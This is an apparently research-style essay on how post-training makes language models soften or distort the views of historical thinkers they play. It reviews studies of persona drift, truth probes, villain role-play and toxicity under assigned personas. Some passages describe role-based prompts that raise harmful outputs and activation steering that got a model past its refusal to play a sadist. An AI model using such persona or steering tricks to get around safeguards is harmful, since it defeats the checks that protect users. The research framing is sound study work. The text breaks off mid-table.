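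*The Neutral Mask* (2026) studied five patterns of internal activity that respond to political content, each identified by reading the tweets that activated it most. The patterns appeared occasionally in a base model but on none of 84 prompts in its finished version. The paper nevertheless argues that training made the model more neutral without removing its underlying partisan structure. If so, playing a figure such as Maistre might still bring out political views that the assistant doesn't express by default. But the paper covers one model and a few hand-picked patterns, which may describe the base version better than the finished one.

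If the habit of balance carries over into roles, it would make thinkers converge toward the even-handed answer a model gives unprompted, rather than toward the model's preferred policy. In the panel of five thinkers, suppose every answer moves halfway to 0, the middle of the scale. Kant goes from −1 to −0.5, and Bentham from +1 to +0.5. The slope is 0.5, as in the earlier example of projection, but the fixed point is 0 instead of 0.8.

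With that panel, a researcher would struggle to tell balanced phrasing from coding errors, which pull the fixed point toward the panel's mean of −0.2. The two would be easier to tell apart with a panel of mostly death penalty defenders.

### Testing one panel at every checkpoint

Nobody appears to have tested a panel of thinkers on successive checkpoints of one open model. Olmo 3 would suit this because its developers have released the base model and a version from each later stage. A study could work like this:

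1. Choose at least twenty thinkers, with the panel's mean far from both the model's default and the middle of the scale.
2. Put the same questions to every checkpoint, with and without the role.
3. For each checkpoint, report the slope, the fixed point, the spread of repeated answers and the share of undecided ones.
4. Write pairs of faithful and softened answers in advance, and record the probability that each checkpoint gives to both.

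If the slope is already low in the base model, later writing about the thinkers is a likely cause. If it drops after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers are the more likely cause, and if it drops after DPO, the preference pairs are more likely. If the slope stays the same while repeated answers become more alike, the answers have lost variety but the thinkers haven't converged.

The prepared pairs give a more direct measure, because they don't depend on which answers the model produces. Suppose the base model gives the faithful Kant three times the probability of the softened one. After supervised fine-tuning the two are equally likely, and after DPO the softened Kant is four times as likely as the faithful one. The examples then shifted the log ratio towards the softened Kant by ln 3 (about 1.1), and the preference pairs shifted it by a further ln 4 (about 1.4). Christian and colleagues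 use similar differences between two models' log probabilities to work out what a reward model would have to favour to turn one model into the other.

To avoid putting the base model at a disadvantage, every checkpoint should also complete the same unfinished document, such as a printed interview with Kant. The researcher should compare the Instruct version with the Think version's first checkpoint as well as with the base model, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from that checkpoint. The versions trained only on maths or code could show whether further training of any kind affects how the model portrays the thinkers.

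A model with 7 billion weights may also know little about Maistre. To test this, the researcher could ask each checkpoint to pick Maistre's real view from several options. If later checkpoints still pick correctly but portray him as milder, post-training has changed how the model plays him without erasing what it knows.

Olmo 3's published stages don't include training the model toward a written description of its character, so a researcher would have to add that stage. They could make two copies of the Instruct model and train each on a different constitution. The constitutions would differ only in whether the model should keep its own values in every role or voice historical figures faithfully. If both copies portrayed Kant the same way, the instruction about roles would have made no difference.

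## Why a played role slips back toward the default during a conversation

A simulated thinker can start out faithful to the historical record and move away from it as the conversation goes on. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests this with a single follow-up message. In one example, a model playing Charles Darwin states that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance filling all of space. Most physicists of Darwin's day accepted this, but physicists now reject it. The user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The simulated Darwin answers that he is "no physicist" and that the question is "quite beyond my competence".

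He still sounds like Darwin, but the model was playing Darwin in about 1882, when few experts disagreed, so he had no good reason to accept what the user said. The retreat is partly in character, though, because the researchers had described Darwin to the model as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. One exchange can't show whether the model was imitating that modesty or returning to what it treats as true, so the study compared thousands of claims and also measured what happened inside the model.

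### Beliefs of the period, and a probe for truth

The study used 15 historical roles, of which ten were real people, including Machiavelli, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each role, Claude wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the aether exists but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if the model treats them differently, the role is the likely reason.

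Sturgeon and colleagues gave models these roles in four ways:

- A prompt described the person's identity, period, manner and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life came before the conversation, without naming the person.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a written description of the person. The model learned to prefer answers in character to its usual ones, and then to describe itself as that person.

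To see whether a role changed more than the model's words, the researchers used a truth probe. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for 800 true and 800 false statements, then fitted a weighted sum that tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x values are the activations, the w values are the fitted weights, and b is a constant. The researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If training raises a claim's score from 0.1 to 0.6, it has moved half the distance between a typical falsehood and a typical truth.

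They also wrote each period belief into the simulated person's lines and challenged it with the same two sentences used on Darwin. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief, to see whether the model would reason from it.

| Model and training | Rise in truth score | Belief defended | Belief used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
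| Llama 3.3 70B, character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, persona fine-tuning | 0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B, character training | 0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

The fine-tuned Llama almost always identified itself as the assigned person, so it had taken on the role, but it didn't hold on to the person's beliefs. Prompting, which is all that most users can do, led to even fewer defences of those beliefs than fine-tuning.

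Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. The fine-tuned Llama defended 64.9% of claims that were accepted in the person's time and are still considered true, although the challenge was worded identically. It defended only 0.5% of the false claims that the person would have rejected. The role therefore made the model somewhat more likely to defend period beliefs, but whether a claim is true today made far more difference. Claims with higher truth scores were also more likely to survive the challenge, though this relationship was weak. When the model didn't defend a belief, it sometimes hedged instead of withdrawing it.

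The figure of 0.124 may not be directly comparable with the 0.05, because elsewhere in the paper it is the rise in period beliefs relative to the matched false claims. It also comes from a layer of Llama where the probe failed the researchers' check on text in chat format. At a deeper layer, where the probe passed, the relative rise was 0.201 after character training and close to zero after persona fine-tuning. The ordering of the two methods is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

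For comparison, the researchers also trained Llama on bad medical advice, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After this training, scores for claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Training can evidently change what a model represents as true, although training it to talk like Darwin hardly changes this.

### From facts to moral views

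Applying these results to Kant's ethics requires an extra inference, because most of the claims were factual. The instructions for writing period beliefs allowed outdated social assumptions but ruled out religious claims and anything still debatable, so Kant's view that murderers must die would not have qualified. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. In that case, a low score for a statement about the aether would not show that the model represents it as false.

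A role may change a model's evaluations more than its representation of facts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict a model's preferences from its activations. When Gemma 3 had no role, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When Gemma was prompted to be evil, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The scores from a comparison probe that used only the text of the conversations didn't reverse, so the change probably reflects how Gemma evaluated the tasks rather than just the wording of the prompt.

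Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that persist under every role and found no clear evidence of them. This counts against the idea that a model keeps the same fixed values whichever thinker it simulates. But an evil character is a much cruder role than Kant, and choosing a task is different from judging whether a state may execute someone. A study of moral views would need to repeat the challenge test with claims such as Aristotle's defence of slavery, matched with moral claims he would have rejected.

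### The Assistant as one character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one account of how a role could coexist with the assistant instead of replacing it. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, both real and fictional, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users are then mostly talking to this character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

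On this view, a model asked to answer as Kant could simulate Kant directly, as a base model might, or it could simulate the Assistant playing Kant. The second possibility would explain why the simulated Darwin kept Darwin's manners but no longer believed in the aether. The result would also make sense if the model had learned from modern authors who write dialogue for Darwin while knowing that the aether doesn't exist. Sturgeon and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

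Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model is from the Assistant at a given moment. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. These averages differed most along a direction with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards, prophets and ghosts at the other. The models' default state was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations in the default state minus the average across the roles.

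Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activations while it writes pushes the model toward or away from the Assistant. In one test, Llama 3.3, playing an author who advocates the subjugation of women, was asked how to design social institutions. Without a push, it proposed limiting women in politics to advisory roles. With a push toward the Assistant, it proposed education and training programmes for women. In most such tests, the pushed models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

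That change closely resembles projection. When a model playing Kant answers a question about women's votes by recommending better schools, it has likewise replaced Kant's values with its own defaults. The experiment shows that movement along the axis can cause this, but not that ordinary conversations push a model as hard as the researchers did.

Some thinkers may be further from the Assistant than others. "Zealot" was among the roles least like the default in two of the three models, and when Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the Assistant, the models' completions mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. A simulated Luther may therefore be harder to sustain than a simulated Mill, although nobody has placed either man on the axis. Distance from the Assistant doesn't measure a role's morals, since the angel and the demon were about equally far from it in Qwen 3,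 but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

A conversation can also pull a model away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no assigned role. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or editing, but moved away from it in emotional conversations and discussions of their own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. By analogy, asking a simulated Luther to put his objections to indulgences in a table may move the model toward the Assistant, while asking him to describe his terror in the monastery may keep it away.

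Lu and colleagues propose a safety method that stops a model from moving too far from its default Assistant persona. It cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. None of the benchmarks tested role-play, and the method might also make it harder for a model to voice Maistre.

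### Long conversations

A role can also fade when nobody challenges it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

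The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and added the same test questions at each point. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, more steeply in the practical conversations. Even the longest conversation fitted comfortably within the amount of text each model can process, so the models hadn't run out of room.

A personality test gives the closest match to the three numbers needed to measure projection. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had reference scores for each character (like h), scores for the models with no role (like d) and scores for the simulated characters (like s). As the conversations grew longer, s moved away from h and toward d, especially when the user wanted practical help. The test measures traits such as agreeableness, so the scores don't show that a character's moral views moved too. But the characters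 at first complied with harmful requests more often than the models did with no role, and this difference shrank as the conversations continued.

These results complicate the finding that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the final question the same, but the answers still changed depending on what came before it. The earlier conversation seems to matter as well as the latest message.

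One likely reason is that the role instruction becomes a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. In the formula for a reply's probability, the context c includes every earlier message and reply. A role description of 200 tokens makes up half of a 400-token context but less than 0.3% of a 75,000-token one. After dozens of recipes and itineraries, much of the remaining text reads like an assistant's work, which makes similar replies likely. The model's own lapses also stay in the context, so one softened answer while playing Kant could make another more likely. No one has yet measured how much each of these effects contributes.

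Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Stick to your Role!*, that characters played by a model lose their distinct values in long conversations. They had models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, talk about unrelated subjects such as chess or grammar, and then answer a questionnaire about values. They checked whether the characters' scores stayed in the same order from one subject to another, for example whether Gandalf always scored higher on benevolence than Sauron. For Mixtral, the most stable model, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43. Among real people followed from age 20 to 28, the correlation was 0.66.

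However, each character's own ranking of values stayed fairly steady. A given character might still rank tradition above pleasure whatever the conversation had been about. If individual rankings are steady but the differences between characters are not, the characters have probably become alike. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the characters drift toward a similar set of values, and suspect that training models to be assistants is the cause. This convergence counts as projection only if the shared values are the model's defaults. The test of longer conversations also covered only one model, which is now old.

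Most people will never see the full effect, because a conversation of 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in WildChat. This kind of drift is less of a risk for a museum exhibit that starts a new conversation with each visitor than for a tutor that plays Kant for a whole term in a single conversation.

### When the user asks "Are you sure?"

Asking a simulated thinker whether it is sure can introduce a mistake, even though people often ask chatbots this question to catch mistakes. If a simulated Kant first forbids lying to a murderer and then, when challenged, concedes that there may be exceptions, the concession is no evidence that the first answer was wrong. The user has to check Kant's 1797 essay on lying. Asking again in a new conversation can show whether the concession depended on the challenge, but both answers could still be wrong.

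A study that records only first answers could miss a large error that appears after one follow-up message. Suppose a model at first places all five thinkers correctly on the death penalty, so the slope is 1, and the researcher then challenges every answer. Suppose also that, at rates borrowed from the factual test, the model defends 14% of the answers from Kant, Maistre and Mill, who oppose its default, and 65% of those from Beccaria and Bentham, who are closer to it. If every undefended answer becomes undecided and scores 0, Kant's average goes from −1 to −0.14 and Bentham's from +1 to 0.65. The slope falls to about 0.38. The rates may be quite different for moral views.

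The wording of the challenge matters too. "Many experts disagree" leaves unclear when the experts lived, which can lead a model to bring in present-day opinion. A researcher could compare it with "Beccaria disagrees", an objection Kant answered in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. If the simulated Kant keeps his position against Beccaria but abandons it when told that unnamed experts disagree, the model is probably treating the experts' view as present-day opinion.

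The researcher should also challenge softened answers. The simulated Kant would start by demanding execution in half of the conversations and by recommending mercy in the other half. If he abandons both positions equally often, he is giving in to the user. If he abandons execution much more often than mercy, the challenge is moving him toward the model's default.

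## How harmlessness training changes the voicing of repugnant views

Harmlessness training teaches a model to refuse or soften harmful and offensive content, usually through preference training on answers to risky requests. This can conflict with playing a thinker whose documented position is offensive. "Some people are slaves by nature" is a faithful answer when a model is playing Aristotle, but it would be a terrible answer from the model as an assistant. Only the role instruction distinguishes the two cases, so a model whose harmlessness training included few historical roles may avoid the sentence in both.

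Suppose a user asks a simulated Aristotle whether anyone should be a slave. He could depart from the *Politics* in at least six ways (the replies are invented):

- Refusal: "I can't argue in favour of slavery."
- Apology: "I defended slavery, and I now deeply regret it."
- Denial or minimising: "I was only describing the customs of Athens."
- Omission: He says that a household consists of husband and wife, and parents and children. He leaves out the third relationship in the *Politics*, between master and slave.
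- Modern disclaimer: He gives his real argument, then adds, "Historians today rightly condemn this view."
- A milder view: "Some people need guidance, but nobody may own them."

The disclaimer probably does the least damage, because the user still gets Aristotle's argument. The apology also includes the view he held, but adds a change of mind he never had. Omitting the view may be the hardest to notice, since every sentence in the answer can still be true.

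A refusal at least doesn't mislead the user about Aristotle, and a model that refuses may still be able to play the part. When Gilg and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 to play a sadist, it replied that it was "programmed to be a harmless AI assistant" and recommended empathy. They then gave it the same prompt while slightly altering its internal activations, and it played a gloating sadist.

### An app full of regrets

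In January 2023, the software engineer Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate 20,000 people. Vice's *An AI Chatbot Connects You With Pol Pot, Jeffrey Epstein, and Jesus* reports that he chose the people who were most popular when they were alive, because he thought language models had the most information about them.

Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the app's Henry Ford about his antisemitism. Cooper told The Forward that he chose the subject because he expected the app to fail there, while he thought a question about the assembly line would only get a stock encyclopedia answer (*Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*, 2023). The simulated Ford said that he did not hate Jewish people and that his anti-Jewish articles "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret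 them". The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* quotes the simulated Ford blaming his reputation on "a few isolated incidents", although the real Ford's newspaper had published anti-Jewish articles for years.

The app's Nazi figures also expressed remorse. Heinrich Himmler directed the Holocaust as head of the SS, but the app's version of him said that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret the "terrible acts" committed under his command. The real Himmler told SS leaders in Posen in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history.

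Ford is a less clear case than the news coverage suggests, because he did apologise in public. In 1927, while he faced a libel suit, his office issued a statement in his name that asked Jews for forgiveness and withdrew the articles. Louis Marshall, the president of the American Jewish Committee, had drafted it, and historians doubt that Ford meant it. In 1938 he accepted a medal from Nazi Germany. A simulated Ford set in 1927 could repeat the apology accurately, but one set in 1922 could not, and "a few isolated incidents" is false at any date. A user can't tell whether the app drew on the 1927 statement or made the regret up. In Popular Science's *'Historical' AI chatbots aren't just inaccurate*, the historian Ekaterina Babintseva objects that ChatGPT "blackboxes its sources", which is also true of the app.

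Cooper told the Post that it was as if the ghosts of all these people "have hired the same PR consultants". An American carmaker and the head of the SS had given much the same answer. Cooper thought the app should not be in classrooms "in any form".

Harmlessness training is a plausible cause, but the reporting doesn't establish it. According to The Forward, when a Reddit user pointed out that GPT-3 flags controversial content, the developer acknowledged this as a limitation. But the flagging could come from a separate filter rather than the model's training. The model may also have been agreeing with users whose questions showed disapproval. It went along with other suggestions from users, as when Cooper asked the app's Fred Trump about playing beer pong with Senator Joseph McCarthy and it described the game.

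### An Anne Frank who avoided blame

Chatbots can also soften the words of historical figures whose own views were not repugnant, if the subject is painful enough. The Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried an Anne Frank chatbot from SchoolAI, which makes chatbots for classrooms. Wilkins quotes its reply in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*: "Instead of focusing on blame, let's remember the importance of learning from the past." Schönemann said the bot violated every premise of Holocaust education.

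The real Anne Frank did assign blame. In October 1942 she wrote in her diary that no two peoples in the world were greater enemies than the Germans and the Jews. She wrote the line Wilkins quotes, about people being "really good at heart", in July 1944, three weeks before her arrest, and none of her writing from the camps survives.

SchoolAI gave its own explanation in *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025). Its prompts had told the chatbot to keep replies short, stay in character and focus on the lesson's theme. When a user asked "Who killed you?", the chatbot answered that it had died of illness in a concentration camp, then changed the subject to "building a better future". SchoolAI found nothing in the prompts that directly minimised historical events, but concluded that the instructions to be concise and stay in character had often kept out important context.

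Brevity can't fully explain the answer, because "the Nazis" would have been shorter. The hopeful ending could have come from the lesson's theme or from habits the model learned in post-training.

SchoolAI then told its historical figures to answer hard questions directly and to add context even if this meant stepping out of character. In its example of the new behaviour, the simulated Anne Frank says that she died in Bergen-Belsen in early 1945, after more than two years in hiding. The reply includes a note in square brackets that the Nazi regime orchestrated the Holocaust. She then says that "despite the tragedy" she believed in the goodness of people.

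The new answer is more informative, but the portrayal is only slightly more faithful. SchoolAI's note mentions the Nazis, but the Anne character still doesn't say who deported her. She also closes by presenting a diary entry from before her arrest as a judgment on everything that happened to her. The note is a modern disclaimer placed outside the character's speech, so users can at least see which words are the company's.

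### How well models play fictional villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models play immoral characters less well than moral ones. They used 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels that Gemini 2.5 Pro had assigned. Each model received a character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

Language models then rated the performances. They listed every inconsistency with the character's profile and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

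S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·Dₘ + 0.15·T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the highest single severity, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of error in a longer performance. A character who speaks four times and makes two mistakes, with severities of 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The largest drop, 0.43, came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so selfishness seems to cause most of the difficulty, even without malice. The total drop of 0.59 is modest, since one extra point of severity per character would account for it if the performances were equally long.

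The raters are also language models and may share the tested models' weaknesses. A rater that misjudges how a schemer would behave could penalise a good performance or overlook a bad one.

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, partly because negative traits had a higher average penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16). But loyal paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). They also note that Claude models, which they consider highly safety-aligned, ranked lower at playing villains than in general chat, though Qwen3-max came last. The study did not measure how much harmlessness training each model had or compare versions of a model with and without it.

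Some failures replaced a villain's cunning with open aggression. In a scene where two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel confront each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threaten violence, while GLM-4.6, the best at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than open aggression. A model might similarly turn Maistre's calm argument for the executioner into a rant, which would caricature his view rather than soften it.

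### The same model before and after preference training

A later study comes closer to the missing comparison. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested a 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 model before and after DPO, a form of preference training. Each version acted out scenes with three characters, and GPT-4o scored how closely they followed their profiles:

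| Cast | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| At most one immoral character | 15.88 | 16.67 |
| Two or three immoral characters | 13.44 | 7.01 |

Before DPO, the difference in fidelity between the two kinds of cast was not statistically significant. After it, fidelity for the immoral casts had fallen by almost half. Storyline quality rose for both, so the model had not simply become worse at fiction.

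This is the best available evidence that preference training makes models play immoral roles less faithfully, though it doesn't isolate the effect of harmlessness training, because DPO changes many behaviors at once. Jun and colleagues compared the two stages in only one model. They also acknowledge that conflict and manipulation may be hard to write for reasons unrelated to training.

Jun and colleagues argue that the scores don't simply reflect a bias in GPT-4o, the judge, toward pleasant characters. They point to a technique that strengthens the immoral parts of a profile while the model writes. It raised the fidelity score of a Qwen model's immoral casts from 6.39 to 14.38, but a judge with that bias should have lowered the score.

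In the same study, adding immoral characters reduced performance most steeply when the immorality lay in the characters' goals and moral values. Performance stayed fairly stable for personality traits such as extraversion. A simulated Maistre might therefore keep his severe manner but lose his reasons for it.

### Roles that make a model more offensive

Other experiments have found that a role can weaken a model's restraint. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to the model behind ChatGPT, 69 of them well-known people such as politicians, journalists and athletes. Most of the analysis used prompts that asked the model to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject. Software rated each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest rating out of five attempts. They also estimated how often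 the model answered such requests instead of declining.

| Persona | Answered | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 |
| "A good person" | 17% | 0.06 |
| Businesspeople | 52% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 86% | 0.40 |
| "A bad person" | 96% | 0.62 |

Harmlessness training doesn't always prevent a model from voicing offensive material in a role, but the prompts asked for abuse. When the model only had to continue a piece of text, dictator personas averaged 0.16, compared with 0.09 for no persona.

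Toxicity scores also don't measure how accurately a model represents a person's views. The simulated Steve Jobs called the European Union "a bureaucratic nightmare", but Deshpande and colleagues didn't check whether the real Jobs thought so. Software that detects rude or hateful language might also give a low toxicity score to Aristotle's case for slavery, because he makes it without insults.

The same model could produce a dictator who insults a country on request and a Himmler who repents. The dictator's user asked for hostility, while Himmler's user asked him to account for his crimes, which gave the model an opening to make him apologise.

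More recent tests also disagree. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 played eight toxic characters and answered a questionnaire on moral values. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness, so these models could at least express disregard for both when playing a role.

In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer survey questions using the profiles of real respondents, then rewrote the profiles to make the people selfish and tolerant of harm. With three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rewritten characters could be less optimistic about fairness than before, but they never scored below the average for real people on helping others, avoiding harm or giving socially approved answers.

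One of the two studies compared the characters with the model's own answers, and the other compared them with human respondents. Li and colleagues also started from ordinary people's profiles, which may have made the characters less malicious.

Across the wider set of models, with the original profiles, the bias was small. On harm avoidance, it averaged 0.066, where one step on a four-option question counts as 0.25. That is equivalent to about a quarter of the respondents each choosing an answer one step kinder. The bias rose after instruction tuning in four of five sizes of Qwen2.5, which suggests that post-training is a source.

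Li and colleagues conclude that aligned models have partly lost the ability to imitate less benevolent people. But Gemma produced a sadist once researchers altered its activations, and Qwen's immoral characters were recovered without retraining. Both results suggest that some of the ability is suppressed rather than lost. None of these studies used the strongest models of autumn 2026 or compared a model's portrayal of a thinker with his own writings.

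### From villains to philosophers

Aristotle defended slavery, but his concessions to its critics show that he did not have a villain's manner. A description of him would include few of the traits that models struggled to portray in the villain study, such as deceit and hypocrisy. If harmlessness training mainly affects how models portray cruel or dishonest behaviour, it could leave a simulated Aristotle largely unchanged.

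If the effect of the training depends on moral content, however, models will voice Aristotle less well despite his calmness. The sharp decline for characters with immoral goals and values supports this possibility. Aristotle might even be harder to voice than Joffrey, because a story usually makes clear that its villain is wrong, while a philosopher gives reasons that a reader might accept. But models are trained on many neutral summaries of Aristotle's argument and may treat it as ordinary scholarship.

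The villain study can't settle this, because it rated performances rather than arguments. *RoleCDE* (2026) similarly criticizes the benchmark for focusing on the quality of a portrayal instead of modelling the reasons for a character's decisions. A simulated Aristotle could sound right throughout and still abandon his defence of natural slavery.

The amount of detail in the prompt may also matter. The fictional characters came with profiles that spelled out their values, but a user who types "You are Aristotle" supplies only a name. *Breaking the Assistant Mold* (2026) found that characters from two existing generation systems overwhelmingly agreed with statements about what people ought to do, so they had little moral variety. A model given only Aristotle's name might fill in his unstated values the same way.

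A researcher could test whether a model reacts to tone or content by having it voice both Aristotle and William Lloyd Garrison, the American abolitionist who promised in 1831 to be "as harsh as truth". Aristotle defended slavery calmly, while Garrison condemned it furiously. A model that softens Garrison's language but leaves Aristotle's argument alone is reacting to tone. If it keeps Garrison's harshness but gives Aristotle doubts about slavery, it is reacting to the view. Running the test on two otherwise identical models, only one of which had harmlessness training, would show how much of either change that training causes.

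## Whether a model should voice repugnant views faithfully

Even if a developer could keep harmlessness training from changing the views a model gives Aristotle, the developer would still have to decide whether the model should defend slavery in his voice. This involves two decisions that are easy to confuse: whether a model playing Aristotle may soften his views, and whether it should play him at all. The model could instead report what he thought, quote him, or surround his speech with notes that identify and answer it.

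### Reasons to let Aristotle defend slavery

A model that softens Aristotle's views gives users a false belief about the past, which can lead to other false beliefs. The Week's *Artificial history* makes this argument about Google's Gemini, which drew Black men and Asian women in German uniforms when users asked for soldiers of the Second World War. The article describes a hypothetical pupil who learns from such a system that white men in eighteenth-century America treated women and Black people as equals. The pupil might then wonder why anyone needed a civil rights movement.

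However, a model can report a figure's views truthfully without playing the figure, for example by stating that Aristotle defended slavery. The argument from truth therefore rules out playing a softened Aristotle, but it doesn't require the model to play a faithful one.

Those three words don't explain how an intelligent man who knew the objections to slavery came to defend it. Someone who has followed his argument step by step may be quicker to notice when a person today argues that some group is better off under another's control. But the discussion in the *Politics* is short and has gaps, and a fluent model may fill them, making the case for slavery look better than it was. To voice him faithfully, the model has to keep the weak points too.

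Softening can also wrong the victims. When a chatbot playing Himmler says events went further than he intended, it denies that he meant to kill the people he killed. Grigorian and Yaghoobian object to filtering old prejudices out of a historical model for a similar reason. But victims and their descendants may object even more to hearing a perpetrator speak at all. Enslaved Athenians left almost no writing, so an app can simulate conversations with their masters but not with them. Making Aristotle more faithful doesn't correct this, so the designer would have to add what historians know about the enslaved, such as the thousands who worked in the silver mines at Laurion.

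John Stuart Mill gave another reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people don't fully understand their own opinions until they have heard the opposing arguments from someone who believes them and will "defend them in earnest". For example, many people would say that slavery is wrong because everyone can reason. Aristotle's argument raises the question of whether it would be acceptable to own someone who couldn't, which a softened version would not. Most people would presumably say no, so the ability to reason was not their real objection.

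A language model may not meet Mill's condition, since it has no settled belief in natural slavery. Mill's point also covers true opinions, so it applies even if, as some people would say, the wrongness of slavery needs no further testing. The example tests someone's reasons for opposing slavery without questioning whether to oppose it.

### Reasons to keep a model out of the part

If a class questions a simulated Luther and it answers faithfully, the school's software may tell a Jewish pupil that rulers should burn down synagogues. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that public hatred undermines people's assurance that others accept them as equals. One reply is that everyone knows the words are Luther's, just as a theatre audience knows that a villain's words are not the actor's. That reply is more convincing when an adult has asked to hear Luther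 than when a teacher has assigned the exercise to a pupil.

Whether a user feels insulted also depends on the thinker. Nobody today belongs to a recognised group of natural slaves, so Aristotle's argument is less likely than Luther's to hurt a particular user. But Aristotle also thought that women were inferior to men and that non-Greeks were suited to slavery, so his views could still insult most users.

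A first-person argument might also persuade people, especially if nobody answers it. This risk is fairly low for Aristotle's case for natural slavery, because few people today accept his premise that some humans lack reason of their own. Stating his argument accurately exposes this premise, whereas a modernised defence of hierarchy might hide it. The risk is greater for views that still have organised supporters, such as hatred of Jews. Some persuasion is acceptable when a model voices Kant's defence of the death penalty, because informed people still disagree about the issue and a user may want to hear his case at full strength.

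Propagandists could use a simulated thinker too. An antisemite might ask a simulated Luther for a new sermon and post it online. A summary of *On the Jews and Their Lies* adds little danger, since anyone can already find the text online. But a model could also rewrite Luther's hatred in current slang, direct it at a particular synagogue and produce a hundred versions. Developers can reasonably let a model state the documented view while refusing to apply it to present-day targets. Historians would lose little, since such applications aren't part of the historical record.

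Writing in the first person also gives a model's claims false authority. "I held that some men are slaves by nature" sounds like Aristotle's own testimony, although a model composed the sentence and may have got his view wrong. Museum actors speak in the first person too, but someone has usually researched their script. The objection applies equally when a model softens Aristotle's views, so it is no reason to soften them. If anything, softening makes the problem worse, because it lends his authority to a view he rejected.

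Children may find it harder than adults to separate the character from the product, and they often meet these characters at school. But a sanitised past can mislead children too, as in The Week's example. Age seems a better reason to change how a model presents Aristotle's view, and who is present when it does, than to change the view itself.

### What talking to a model of 1930 did to people

*Time Machine Experiments* provides some evidence on the arguments about understanding and about persuasion. In this experiment, 240 adults in the United States and Britain talked with either Talkie, the time-locked model trained on text from before 1931, or GPT-5.5. The main analysis was preregistered.

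Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people did 20 and 100 years ago. They then learned which model they would talk to, talked with it briefly, and predicted its verdicts on four moral questions, with up to three attempts at each. One question, adapted from a 1936 poll, asked whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support the household. After another conversation, they repeated the ratings.

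| Rating of how much people valued being good | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago, rated by Talkie users | 5.49 | 4.66 |
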